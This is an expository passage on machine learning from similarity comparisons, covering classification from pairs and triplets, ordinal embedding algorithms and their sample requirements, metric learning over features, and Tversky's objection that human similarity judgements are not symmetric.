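*Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary* (2020) explains why same-or-different answers are enough to separate two classes, even when the classes are the same size. Its classifier gives each item a positive or negative score and predicts "same" when two scores have the same sign. If it misclassifies a share e of the items, it gets a share 2e(1 − e) of the pairs wrong. The pair error is 18 per cent whether the item error is 10 or 90 per cent, because a classifier with 90 per cent item error separates the classes as well as one with 10 per cent, but with the class names swapped. Reducing the pair error therefore improves the boundary but doesn't determine which class is which.

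A few labels can show which class name belongs to which group. If the classes are unequal in size and we know which is larger, the pairs can also show this. We count a prediction of the larger class as +1 and the smaller as −1, and an answer of "same" as +1 and "different" as −1. The average product of an item's prediction and its pair's answer is (1 − 2e)(2π − 1), where e is the classifier's error rate and π is the larger class's share of the items. This average is positive when the names are assigned correctly.

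Giving the larger class's name to the larger predicted group can fail. If 70 per cent of the photographs show dogs and the rest show cats, a classifier that is right about 60 per cent of the dogs and 90 per cent of the cats puts only 45 per cent of the photographs in its dog group. The rule would therefore swap the two names, raising the error rate from 31 to 69 per cent.

The table shows error rates on five standard datasets for this method, the inner-product loss and ordinary training on labels. For models trained on pairs, swapped class names don't count as errors.

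| Collection | Pairs | Product of scores | Inner-product loss | Labels | Always choosing the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 100 | 39.8% | 38.4% | 21.9% | 24% |
| adult | 1,000 | 17.6% | 17.2% | 15.9% | 24% |
| codrna | 100 | 24.7% | 32.3% | 11.0% | 33% |
| codrna | 1,000 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 6.3% | 33% |
| ijcnn1 | 100 | 16.6% | 24.9% | 9.1% | 10% |
| ijcnn1 | 1,000 | 7.7% | 7.9% | 7.6% | 10% |
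| phishing | 100 | 12.7% | 12.8% | 7.6% | 32% |
| phishing | 1,000 | 6.5% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 32% |
| w8a | 100 | 31.5% | 31.4% | 10.3% | 3% |
| w8a | 1,000 | 2.6% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 3% |

With 1,000 pairs, both methods came within two percentage points of training on labels. With 100 pairs, they did much worse, and on three of the collections they did worse than always choosing the larger class. These are simple classifiers with few values to estimate, so 1,000 pairs may be far too few for a large neural network trained from scratch.

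### Training from triplets alone

Cui, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Classification from Triplet Comparison Data*, train a two-class classifier from triplets without labels or additional unlabelled items. They assume that the three items in a triplet are drawn independently at random and that a person judges similarity only by their hidden classes. The person accepts the statement "a is at least as similar to b as to c" unless a and c share a class and b is in the other, so ties count in favour of b.

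If 70 per cent of the items are dogs, people would reject 21 per cent of the triplets. In general, the share rejected is π(1 − π), where π is the share of dogs, so it gives an estimate of π. The b items are 81 per cent dogs in the accepted triplets and 30 per cent dogs in the rejected ones, while the a and c items are 70 per cent dogs in both. These are again mixtures of the same two classes in different proportions, so the error rate can be worked out as it was for similar pairs. The method fails if the classes are equal, because all the mixtures are then half dogs.

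The treatment of ties doesn't fit an ordinary triplet question, which makes people choose between b and c. If b and c are in random order, people will choose c half the time, whatever the proportion of each class. The formula would then require π(1 − π) = 0.5, but this product can't exceed 0.25. Ordinary triplet answers would still contain useful information, but researchers would need different formulas to use it. If people chose at random in ties, about 78 per cent of the chosen items and 62 per cent of the others would be dogs.

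Cui and colleagues tested their method on nine collections with a 70 per cent majority. The table shows the accuracy of the better of two versions on each of the three image collections.

| Task | 200 triplets | 500 triplets | 1,000 triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd digits (MNIST) | 71.0% | 75.2% | 80.8% |
| Tops or other fashion items (Fashion-MNIST) | 83.7% | 87.9% | 91.6% |
| Vehicles or animals (CIFAR-10) | 63.1% | 66.3% | 76.4% |

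Accuracy rose steadily with more triplets, but with 1,000 triplets it was still below 70 per cent on two of the other six collections. The experiments did not include a comparison with training on labels.

### Answers from people

None of the accuracy figures so far come from people judging pairs or triplets. In one experiment a network predicted the answers, and in the others the researchers computed them from existing class labels. These experiments show how well a training method can use correct answers, but not whether people can provide them more cheaply or accurately than labels.

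Human errors would weaken the method based on similar pairs. Suppose 70 per cent of the photographs show dogs, and people misjudge 23.4 per cent of pairs, as in the film test, with the same error rate for similar and dissimilar pairs. Dogs would then make up 78 per cent of the photographs in pairs that people call "same", instead of 84 per cent. The share of "same" answers would fall from 58 to 54 per cent, so we would estimate that 65 per cent of all the photographs show dogs, instead of 70.

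*Learning from Similarity-Confidence and Confidence-Difference* (2025) trains on numerical confidence that two items match. To simulate errors, it multiplies each number by a random factor centred on 1. This tests whether the method withstands random noise, but not whether it withstands mistakes people make repeatedly about the same item.

*Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary* also reports a test on a network of citations between medical papers. Its method reached 86.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.7 per cent for training on labels. (The paper calls these figures errors, but its measure of error can't exceed 50 per cent.) The test shows how the method performs when the pair information has real-world noise, but citations aren't judgements of similarity.

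For *Deep Clustering with Incomplete Noisy Pairwise Annotations*, Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2023) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge 8,994 pairs from 10,000 photographs in ten classes, or 0.018 per cent of all possible pairs. The researchers checked the answers and found that 23.09 per cent were wrong. A classifier trained on these answers still correctly classified about 94 per cent of 2,000 new photographs. When trained on 10,000 correct answers computed from labels, it reached 96 per cent.

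Their method extends the inner-product loss to allow for confusion between classes. It multiplies each product p_i q_j by B_ij, the chance that a worker will match an item from class i with one from class j, and adds up the results. If workers often match dogs with wolves, the number for that pair rises, and a "same" answer about a dog and a wolf no longer forces them into one class. Training estimates these numbers along with the classifier. Different combinations of the two can fit the answers equally well, so training also favours classifiers that spread their predictions widely across the classes.

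When the researchers took pair answers from imperfect classifiers instead of people, and 11.2 per cent of the answers were wrong, this correction raised accuracy on new photographs from 66 per cent with the plain inner-product loss to 90 per cent. They didn't report results for the plain loss on the human answers. The closest comparison is a method that combines the plain loss with another training goal, which reached 90 per cent on those answers, against 94 per cent for the corrected version.

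Human answers therefore did less damage than machine answers that were wrong half as often, so the error rate alone is a poor guide to how useful answers are. For example, if the pairs were drawn at random from ten equal classes, always answering "different" would be wrong only about 10 per cent of the time but useless for training.

Much of the accuracy also came from earlier training. Nguyen and colleagues started with a network that had already learned to describe images without labels. Clustering those descriptions without any human answers gave 84 per cent accuracy on the original 10,000 photographs, and adding the answers raised it to 95 per cent. They didn't test how much 8,994 labels, or even a few hundred, would have raised the 84 per cent.

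*Spotted* (2026) describes a system for recognising individual hyenas and leopards in photographs from automatic cameras, a task with no fixed list of classes. An expert judges whether two photographs show the same animal only when the program is uncertain. The program works out what each answer implies about other pairs and uses the results to train a small neural network. It treats the expert's answers as correct, so a wrong match could spread to other photographs and into the training.

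## Placing items on a map from comparisons alone

Ordinal embedding uses only people's answers, whereas most of the classifiers in the last section also learned from descriptions of the items, such as the pixels of a photograph. The program receives a list of triplet judgements, such as "item 12 is closer to item 40 than to item 7", and returns a position for every item.

Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, had people compare lower-case letters and fitted positions to the answers. A simple classifier then used the positions to sort the 25 letters other than y into vowels and consonants. Its only mistake was classifying c as a vowel. Tamuz and colleagues see the classifier's success as a sign that people drew on knowledge that isn't in the pictures. People probably used shape too, since c looks like e and o.

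### From answers to coordinates

Ideally, the program would find the positions that contradict the fewest judgements, but this is hard in general. Even checking whether points on a line can satisfy a whole list of triplets is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo, 2026) proves, assuming an unproved conjecture about computational difficulty, that no fast method can guarantee to satisfy noticeably more triplets than the half that random positions satisfy, even when some map satisfies nearly all of them. These results concern the worst possible lists, and answers that come from a real arrangement of items are usually much easier to fit.

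The number of contradicted judgements also gives the program no hint about which way to move a point, because a small move usually leaves it unchanged. Programs therefore reduce a smoother measure. Soft ordinal embedding, which Terada and von Luxburg introduced in 2014, uses a triplet loss. If people judged a closer to b than to c, the loss is

max(0, 1 + d_ab − d_ac),

where d_ab and d_ac are distances on the map. Suppose the greyhound starts 3 units from the terrier and 2.5 from the canoe, but people judged the terrier closer. The loss is 1.5. Moving the terrier half a unit closer and the canoe half a unit away puts them in the right order and lowers the loss to 0.5. It reaches zero when the canoe is at least one unit farther away than the terrier. Without this margin of 1, the program could get a perfect score by putting every item in the same place.

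*Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis using LLMs* (2026) uses soft ordinal embedding to map medical studies, with triplet answers from a language model. The fitting works as follows:

1. Give every item random coordinates.
2. Take a batch of judgements and work out how a small change in each coordinate would affect their average loss.
3. Move every coordinate a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
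4. Repeat for a fixed number of passes through the judgements, and keep the coordinates that contradicted the smallest share of them.

### Models of how people answer

Other methods start from a formula for the chance that people will pick the nearer item, then look for the positions that make the collected answers most probable. Let u be the squared distance from a to b, and v the squared distance from a to c. In stochastic triplet embedding, the chance that people judge b closer is

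e^(−u)/(e^(−u) + e^(−v)) = 1/(1 + e^(u−v)).

This is the formula that Li, Endo and Kashima extended with a number for each worker's ability. The crowd kernel, the model by Tamuz and colleagues, uses

(μ + v)/(2μ + u + v),

where μ is a small positive number that keeps the answer uncertain even when one of the distances is zero. The heavy-tailed version of stochastic triplet embedding, called t-STE, replaces e^(−u) with (1 + u/α)^(−(α+1)/2), and does the same for v. This falls much more slowly as distance grows. The usual choice for α is one less than the number of dimensions.

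| Squared distances to b and c | Stochastic | Heavy-tailed, two dimensions | Crowd kernel, μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 73% | 60% | 66% |
| 10 and 20 | over 99.9% | 66% | 67% |
| 101 and 102 | 73% | 50% | 50% |

The stochastic model depends only on the difference between the squared distances, so it gives 73 per cent in both the first and last rows. The crowd kernel depends mainly on their ratio. Tamuz and colleagues chose it because many human senses work this way. The last row supports their choice, since few people could reliably tell two such similar distances apart. In two dimensions, the heavy-tailed formula is the same as the crowd kernel's with μ = 1, but the crowd kernel also keeps every item at the same distance from the centre of the map.

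The models also differ in how heavily they penalize a stray answer. Suppose two items lie at squared distances of 1 and 10 from a reference item, and someone picks the farther one as more similar. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that answer's probability, which is 9.0 in the stochastic model, 2.3 in the crowd kernel and 1.9 in the heavy-tailed model. One stray answer can therefore distort a map much more under the stochastic model.

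### What the answers cannot determine

Moving, rotating or reflecting a whole map leaves every distance unchanged, so no triplet answer can determine the map's position, rotation or reflection. The axes therefore have no meaning of their own. In a map of the dogs and cats, greyness might increase along a diagonal, and the direction might change if the program is run again.

If people never make errors, their answers don't determine the scale either, because doubling every distance leaves all the comparisons the same. With only a few items, the answers also don't fully determine the shape. For example, items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line give the same triplet answers as items at 0, 1 and 4. The range of possible shapes narrows as the collection grows. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) cites proofs that, as the number of items approaches infinity, error-free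 comparisons determine everything except position, rotation, reflection and scale.

People's errors can reveal the scale if we know how errors depend on distance. Under the stochastic model, two squared distances differ by 1 if people pick the nearer item 73 per cent of the time, and by 2 if they pick it 88 per cent of the time. Adding a constant to every squared distance would leave these differences unchanged. But *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) proves that, with more than d + 2 items, only one constant gives distances that are possible in d dimensions. For example, items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have squared distances of 1, 4 and 9. Adding 1 to each gives distances of about 1.4, 2.2 and 3.2, which no three points on a line can have, because the two shorter distances add up to 3.7.

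The accuracy of a scale found this way depends on the answer model. If people's answers depended twice as strongly on the difference in squared distances as the model assumes, every distance on the map would be about 1.4 times its correct value.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

Adding dimensions makes it easier to fit the collected answers, so a good fit doesn't show that the number of dimensions is right. Researchers usually set some answers aside, fit maps with different numbers of dimensions to the rest, and keep the map that best predicts the ones set aside. Canal and colleagues chose four dimensions for food photographs this way, using 500 triplets. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) relied on earlier human data instead. They mapped 128 of the THINGS objects in 30 dimensions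 because 30 accounted for over 95 per cent of the variation in the embedding of people's judgements.

*LORE* (2026) finds the number of dimensions while fitting the map. It penalises maps with more dimensions, so it keeps a dimension only if the dimension improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

Satisfying every comparison can take many dimensions. For n items, n − 1 dimensions are always enough if the answers don't contradict one another. *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors* (Chatziafratis and Indyk, 2024) proves that some sets of answers need at least n/2, which is 500 dimensions for 1,000 items. The proof shows that there are more possible sets of answers than maps with fewer dimensions can produce. If only k items ever serve as the reference, k dimensions are enough to preserve every comparison.

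Allowing some errors doesn't always make it possible to use far fewer dimensions. Arvanitakis and colleagues show that for any D of at least 240, there are lists of triplets that some map in D dimensions satisfies completely, while every map with fewer than a certain fraction of D dimensions satisfies barely more than half of the triplets.

These lists consist of randomly chosen triplets, with each answer decided by a coin toss. If the collection is large enough (far more than 57,600 items when D is 240), the answers probably won't contradict one another, and a map in D dimensions has enough freedom to fit them all. A map with far fewer dimensions can't fit so many random answers. But even the map that fits every answer would get about half of any new coin tosses wrong, so a perfect fit is poor evidence for a map unless it is also tested on answers that weren't used to make it. People's answers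 have much more structure than coin tosses, so the theorem doesn't imply that a map of human judgements will fail if it has too few dimensions.

### How many answers a map needs

On a line, the answer to "is a closer to b or to c?" shows whether a lies on b's side or c's side of their midpoint. A well-chosen question can therefore rule out half the places where a might belong, so about ten questions are enough to place it among 1,000 other items. In d dimensions, each item needs roughly d times as many questions, so placing n items takes on the order of n·d·log n answers.

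In *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, Jamieson and Nowak proved that recovering the arrangement of n items in d dimensions takes at least on the order of dn log n answers, even if the researcher chooses each question in light of earlier answers. For 1,000 items in five dimensions, dn log n is about 35,000 with natural logarithms and 50,000 with base 2. The larger figure is about one in 10,000 of the 498.5 million possible triplets.

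This lower bound doesn't guarantee that so few answers are enough. *Revealing the Basis* (2018) describes an algorithm that matches it, but only for certain "ideal" collections. Jain and colleagues prove that n·d·log n random triplets, up to a constant factor, are enough to predict new answers well on average, even when some answers are wrong. This is an easier goal than recovering the arrangement, because a map that does well on average can still be wrong about many close calls. Jain and colleagues also assume that the items really have positions in d dimensions, that errors are independent, and that people are more likely than not to pick the nearer item.

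The constant factor in their guarantee is very large. Suppose no item in the example is more than one unit from the centre of the map, and we want the average penalty on new answers to be within 0.1 of the best possible (guessing has a penalty of 0.69). The main term of their formula alone requires about 4 billion answers, eight times the number of different triplets. The proof shows how the number of answers required grows with the number of items and dimensions, but a researcher can't use it to decide how many to collect.

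In *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (2019), Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues computed error-free triplet answers from items with known positions, then tried to recover the positions from the answers. On most collections, no algorithm did better than random positions with fewer than half of n·d·log n answers. Results improved sharply between half of n·d·log n and the full number, and twice that number gave good maps.

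Answers from real people contain less information. In the study by Tamuz and colleagues, two people agreed on 58 per cent of random triplets of letters, 65 per cent for floor tiles and 68 per cent for neckties. If all questions were equally hard, each person would be giving the more popular answer about 70, 77 and 80 per cent of the time. An error rate of 30 per cent multiplies the number of answers needed by about six, according to the coin-tossing argument in the section on conflicting answers. Tamuz and colleagues still found that 30 to 40 triplets per item were enough for a good map of a few hundred items, probably because they used only three dimensions and judged the map by how well it helped to find an item.

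Studdiford and colleagues used the formula to plan their data collection. For 128 objects in 30 dimensions, it gives about 26,900 triplets using base-2 logarithms. They collected 35,000 from each of 77 language models and set aside a fifth, which left 28,000 per model for fitting. That is slightly more than the formula requires, so there is little allowance for inconsistent answers.

### Choosing the next question

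Random questions are inefficient when a collection consists of many small groups. In an example from Tamuz and colleagues, n items are divided into ℓ equal groups. A randomly chosen alternative is in the reference item's group only one time in ℓ, so finding every item's group takes on the order of nℓ questions. If the groups form a tree, such as animals divided into mammals and birds and then into smaller branches, a researcher can work down it with about n·log ℓ questions. For 1,000 items in 64 groups, these formulas give 64,000 random questions, or 6,000 using the tree.

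Their adaptive method doesn't need to know the tree. It starts with ten random questions about each item and fits a map. Then, for each item a, it does the following:

1. Treat the positions of all the other items as known, and suppose that a lies at one of them.
2. Use the answer model to work out how well each of these positions agrees with the answers about a so far, which gives each position a probability.
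3. For a sample of possible pairs b and c, calculate how much the answer to "is a closer to b or to c?" would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about where a lies.
4. Ask the question with the largest expected reduction.

After one new question about every item, the program fits the map again and repeats the process, typically for 25 rounds.

The answer model strongly affects which questions this method chooses. Adapting an example from Tamuz and colleagues, suppose someone's hair is either 10 or 11 centimetres long, and we ask whether their hair length is closer to that of a bald person or someone with 21 centimetres of hair. The stochastic model predicts an almost certain answer whichever length is true, so the question seems ideal. The crowd kernel predicts only a 55 per cent chance of the right answer. It predicts 92 per cent if we instead use people with 10 and 11 centimetres of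 hair, making that the better question. These predictions are much closer to what people can do. Tamuz and colleagues report that a logistic model similar to the stochastic one fitted the answers well but led to poor questions.

On a mixture of 225 ties, tiles and flags, 22 questions per item (10 random and 12 adaptive) did as well as 35 random ones, so the random method needed about 60 per cent more questions, though only at certain levels of performance. Tamuz and colleagues expect adaptive questions to help little with very few answers, when the map is too poor to guide the choice of questions, or with very many, when random questions already cover most of what matters. In the food experiment by Wilber and colleagues, the adaptive method also had a lower error than random triplets at equal cost.

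Canal and colleagues improve on this method by measuring how much an answer would reveal about all the items in the question, not only the reference. They choose questions whose answers are hard to predict from the current map, but avoid those that people would answer inconsistently even if the map were perfect. Their rule did better than random choice and the crowd kernel's rule in simulations with 500 points, even when about a third of the simulated answers were wrong. With real people, its maps predicted new answers better than maps built from randomly chosen questions that took the same time to answer. They didn't test the crowd kernel's rule on people. Their maps started from 5,000 existing triplets, so the experiment doesn't show how the rule performs from scratch.

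*Active Metric Learning from Relative Comparisons* (Xiong, Rosales and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that lets people answer "don't know" and avoids questions likely to get that answer. The method requires descriptions of the items and assumes that people judge by hidden classes. It picks the best triplet from a random sample, with 100 candidates for each item, instead of checking every triplet. With 100 items, the chance that this finds one of the top 0.1 per cent of all triplets is over 99.99 per cent. The method did better than two simpler rules for choosing questions.

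Landmark methods, another adaptive approach, use a few items as fixed reference points and collect judgements of how far the others are from them. Vankadara and colleagues tested two such methods and found that they were usually less accurate than the best methods using random triplets, and not consistently faster. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers couldn't fully control how many questions the landmark methods used.

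### Which algorithm works best

Vankadara and colleagues tested ten algorithms in about 500 experiments. The table shows the share of new triplets that some of the maps got wrong in four collections, and the fitting time for one of those collections. Each algorithm except the landmark methods received 2·n·d·log n random triplets.

| Method | Small digit images (1,797) | USPS digits (7,291) | MNIST digits (60,000) | Forest data (581,012) | Time for USPS |
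|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft ordinal embedding | 3% | 2% | 3% | 2% | 1 minute |
| Stochastic | 4% | 4% | 11% | 15% | 4 minutes |
| Heavy-tailed stochastic | 4% | 5% | 20% | 24% | 31 seconds |
| Crowd kernel, fitting coordinates | 16% | 14% | 16% | 6% | 55 seconds |
| Crowd kernel, fitting a matrix | 21% | 35% | too large | too large | 25 seconds |
| Method by Jain and colleagues | 7% | 6% | too large | too large | 5.5 hours |
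| Neural network | 4% | 4% | 13% | 2% | 17 minutes |
| Landmarks, one stage | 23% | 22% | 26% | 24% | 11 minutes |
| Landmarks, two stages | 23% | 25% | 31% | 4% | 28 minutes |

Soft ordinal embedding had the lowest error in every collection, although the neural network equalled it on the forest data. Soft ordinal embedding also satisfied nearly all the triplets used for fitting, so it apparently didn't get stuck in a poor arrangement that no small move could improve, as the neural network did on the MNIST digits.

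The two versions of the crowd kernel use the same answer model, but one adjusts coordinates directly while the other adjusts a matrix with an entry for every pair of items. For 1,000 items in five dimensions, that is a million entries instead of 5,000 coordinates. The size of the matrix also explains why results on speed seem to conflict. Jain and colleagues found their method ten times faster than fitting coordinates in a test with 64 items. With 7,291 items, however, it took hours while the other methods took minutes.

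The answers in the table contain no errors, so these results are a weaker guide to human judgements than they seem. When Vankadara and colleagues added moderate or high levels of noise, soft ordinal embedding lost its lead and performed about as well as the stochastic methods and the coordinate version of the crowd kernel. People disagree about as much as the noisier tests assume, so for crowdsourced answers the choice among these four methods probably matters less than collecting enough answers.

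The researchers also tuned most algorithms on 1,000 evenly spread points and kept those settings for much larger collections, so unsuitable settings may explain some of the high errors. The map with the fewest wrong triplets also isn't always best for other uses. When the researchers predicted forest type from an item's nearest neighbours on the map, the predictions were wrong 29 per cent of the time with soft ordinal embedding and 13 per cent with the neural network.

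### Adding a new item

An ordinal embedding can't place a new item until people have compared it with items already on the map. Tamuz and colleagues estimated that this costs about 15 cents per item. Their workers answered 50 questions in about two minutes, so 35 questions about a new item would take less than a minute and a half. This is affordable for a shop that adds a few ties a week, but not for a search engine that has to place millions of new photographs.

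A more elaborate model doesn't remove this limit if it still receives no description of the items. The neural network in the comparison turns each item's number, written in binary, into a position. It would also produce a position for item 1,001, but that position would be meaningless because the number contains no information about the item.

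## Learning a distance that applies to new items

Unlike an ordinal embedding, a distance learned over the items' features also applies to items that nobody has compared. For photographs, the features are often the outputs of a neural network already trained for another purpose.

Using features can also greatly reduce the number of answers needed. To map a million photographs in ten dimensions, people's answers have to determine ten million coordinates. A rule for combining 512 features has the same number of parameters (adjustable numbers) for a thousand photographs as for a million. But the rule can use only the information in the features. If two dishes taste different but have identical features, any distance between them computed from those features will be zero.

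### Weighted features and one training step

The most rigid rule gives each feature a weight:

d²(x, y) = w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + … + w_p(x_p − y_p)²,

where p is the number of features and no weight is negative. With 512 features, it has 512 parameters.

Training can use a triplet loss. If people judged a closer to b than to c, the loss is

max(0, 1 + d²(a, b) − d²(a, c)).

This loss has the same form as the one for ordinal embedding, except that it uses squared distances and training changes the weights instead of the items' positions. In the earlier example, the greyhound scored (9, 10) for greyness and snout length, the spaniel (1, 4) and the grey cat (9, 1). With both weights at 1, the greyhound's squared distance is 100 to the spaniel and 81 to the cat. If people judged the spaniel closer, the loss is 1 + 100 − 81 = 20.

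The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is the squared difference for the similar pair minus that for the dissimilar pair. This is 64 − 0 = 64 for greyness and 36 − 81 = −45 for snout length. Training moves each weight against its slope. With a step size of 0.005, the weight on greyness falls by 0.32 to 0.68, and the weight on snout length rises by 0.225 to 1.225. The squared distances become 87.6 to the spaniel and 99.2 to the cat.

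The spaniel is now closer by 11.6, which is more than the margin of 1, so the loss and both slopes are zero. The program would learn nothing from seeing this answer again, or from any other answer that already meets the margin.

The step also changed distances to animals outside the triplet. Suppose a brown terrier scores (1, 5) and nobody has compared it with other animals. Its squared distance from the greyhound was 89 before the step, so it was farther away than the cat. With the new weights it is 74.1, so the terrier is now closer than the cat.

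Training also has to limit the size of the weights. Otherwise the program could multiply them all by 100, which would widen every gap that was already in the right direction and meet the margin without changing the order of any distances.

Weighting each feature separately fails when people judge by a combination of features. Suppose people compare boxes by overall size, and the features are height and width. A box that is 1 cm taller and 1 cm wider than the reference differs more in size than one that is 1 cm taller and 1 cm narrower. The weighted rule puts both at the same distance because it squares each difference, which removes the sign.

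### Full and low-rank matrices

A full Mahalanobis distance, d² = (x − y)ᵀM(x − y), can distinguish the two boxes because M also has an entry for each pair of features. M is symmetric, so it has p(p + 1)/2 parameters, or 131,328 for 512 features. Training can use the same loss but has to keep M positive semidefinite. Any local minimum of this loss is also a global minimum.

The usual problem is too few answers. With 5,000 training answers and 131,328 parameters, a model can fit nearly every answer, including the careless ones, and still predict new answers badly.

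A low-rank matrix has far fewer parameters. It has the form M = LᵀL, where L is a table with r rows and p columns. L turns each item's 512 features into r new numbers, and the distance between two items is the straight-line distance between their new numbers. With r = 10, L has 5,120 entries, but rotating the ten new numbers leaves all distances unchanged, so only 5,075 parameters are independent. If r is too small, L discards differences that matter to people.

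Training L directly can get stuck in a poor solution. *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics* (Jain, Mason and Nowak, 2017) avoids this by training M with a limit on the sum of its diagonal entries. The limit favours matrices of low rank, so the researcher doesn't have to fix r in advance.

### Kernels and neural networks

The distances so far depend only on the differences between two items' feature values. If hair length is a feature, people with 1 and 2 cm of hair are as far apart as people with 101 and 102 cm. A kernel distance can treat these pairs differently.

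A kernel is a formula for how closely two lists of features resemble each other. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), is 1 for identical lists and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. To build a kernel distance, a program works out the kernel between an item and each of n training items, recombines the n results into a new list φ(x), and learns a Mahalanobis distance between the new lists:

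d²(x, y) = (φ(x) − φ(y))ᵀM(φ(x) − φ(y)).

M now has n(n + 1)/2 parameters, or 125,250 for 500 training items, however many features there are. Some kernels correspond to infinitely many features, but *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (Tatli, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning this finite matrix fits the answers equally well. Training again minimises a loss on triplets, with a limit on the size of M.

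Tatli and colleagues tested several kernels on points along a spiral, where the true distance was the length of the path along the curve. Two points on neighbouring turns can be close in a straight line but far apart along the spiral. The Gaussian kernel and two others did better than a linear distance, but the sigmoid kernel did not. The extra flexibility of a kernel may therefore bring no improvement if the kernel is poorly chosen.

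A Gaussian kernel can also fail on unusual items. If a new item resembles none of the training items, all its kernel values are close to zero. Two such items have almost the same kernel values, so the learned distance between them is close to zero even if they look nothing alike.

A neural network f learns to compute the new list of numbers for each item, and the distance between items x and y is ‖f(x) − f(y)‖. A small network with 512 inputs, 512 hidden units and 64 outputs has 295,488 parameters, and networks that start from pixels often have millions. *No-Rank Tensor Decomposition Using Metric Learning* (2025) gives the slope of the triplet loss for the dissimilar item's output as 2(z_a − z_c), where z_a and z_c are the outputs for the reference and the dissimilar item. Moving against this slope pushes the dissimilar item directly away from the reference, and a corresponding term pulls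 the similar item closer. The program then calculates which changes to the network's parameters would produce these movements. All items share those parameters, so each step moves other items too.

If the network gives every item the same output, the loss equals the margin but its slopes are all zero, so training stops. Once most triplets are easy, meaning they already meet the margin, the program spends most of its time on answers that don't change the network. *Edgeworth Expansion for Semi-hard Triplet Loss* (2025) notes that results depend heavily on the margin and on the choice of dissimilar items.

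FaceNet, a 2015 paper on face recognition, used triplets in which the dissimilar face was farther from the reference than the similar face, but by less than the margin. The hardest triplets, in which the dissimilar face was closer, often made the network collapse. The pictures were labelled by person, so researchers could form as many triplets as they liked. Researchers who rely on people's judgements can choose only among the triplets people have answered, unless they pay for more. Choosing triplets with a high loss would also select wrong answers more often, so the method seems better suited to reliable labels than to judgements on which people often disagree.

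### How many answers a flexible distance needs

Mathematical guarantees limit how much worse a learned distance will do on new questions than the best distance of the same form. For a linear distance of rank r over p features, Jain, Mason and Nowak prove that this gap shrinks roughly in proportion to √(rp/m), where m is the number of answers. The number of answers needed grows with rp, and halving the gap takes four times as many. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Knowing that only a few features matter doesn't reduce the number of answers needed in the worst case, although it helped slightly in some of their simulations.

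This guarantee covers new questions about a fixed collection of items, which must contain more items than there are features. Tatli and colleagues instead assume that each triplet consists of freshly drawn items, so their guarantee covers new items, but only if those items come from the same source as the training items. For example, it would not cover photographs of boats if the distance was learned from photographs of dogs.

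For a full linear distance, their result requires a number of answers proportional to p², where p is the number of features. For a kernel distance, an effective number of dimensions replaces p, and it can be much smaller than the number of features the kernel creates. For example, a polynomial kernel of degree 2 uses all products of two features. If people's answers depend on only k of these products, a number of answers proportional to k² is enough, apart from a logarithmic factor. If all the products matter equally, the number of answers needed grows with p⁴.

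In simulations with a Gaussian kernel and error-free answers, learning a distance of rank 2 to 70 per cent accuracy took about 1,000 triplets, and rank 10 took about 5,000. A flexible form of distance may therefore need few answers if the true pattern is simple.

Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin*, count only comparisons in which the farther item is more than 1 + α times as far from the reference as the nearer one. They prove that the number of answers needed for n items then grows with n/α², regardless of the number of dimensions, d. Without the margin, it grows with nd, up to a maximum of about n².

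The proof projects the map onto a line in a random direction. Because of the margin, some line will keep noticeably more than half of the comparisons in the right order. But if there are far more than n/α² comparisons and the answers are random, no arrangement on a line can do that well. So no map with the margin can fit every possible set of answers to that many comparisons, however many dimensions it has.

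The table compares these quantities for 512 features or dimensions. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so its values aren't estimates of how many answers to collect.

| What the program learns | Answers grow with | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Linear distance of rank 10 | rp | 5,120 |
| Full linear distance | p² | 262,144 |
| Polynomial kernel, 10 products matter | k² | 100 |
| Polynomial kernel, all products matter | p⁴ | 69 billion |
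| Map of 1,000 items, no margin | nd | 512,000 |
| Map of 1,000 items, 20 per cent margin | n/α² | 25,000 |

As with ordinal embeddings, the constants are too large for planning how many answers to collect. For a full linear distance over 512 features, the formula by Tatli and colleagues, with typical values, gives about 47 billion answers as the number needed to keep the gap below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence.

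The margin result suggests that a network with many outputs may not need more answers than one with few, as long as the comparisons are clear. But the result covers a fixed set of items without features, so it doesn't guarantee anything about new ones. It also leaves out near ties, where people make the most errors. Tatli and colleagues say there is little theory about distances learned by neural networks, so researchers have to rely mostly on testing them.

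### Tversky's objection

Collecting more answers may not help if people's judgements don't behave like distances. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that they often don't, and tested in several ways whether they are symmetric, as distances must be. When 69 students chose between two phrases, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order within each pair reversed between the groups. On average, they gave higher ratings when asked how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one.

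Tversky found the same pattern in people's mistakes about letters flashed on a screen. They mistook a simple letter for a more complex one that contained it, such as F for E, in 17.1 per cent of trials, and made the opposite mistake in 12.4 per cent.

Tversky's alternative, the contrast model, treats each item as a set of features that it either has or lacks. If a has the set A and b has the set B, the similarity of a to b is

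S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A).

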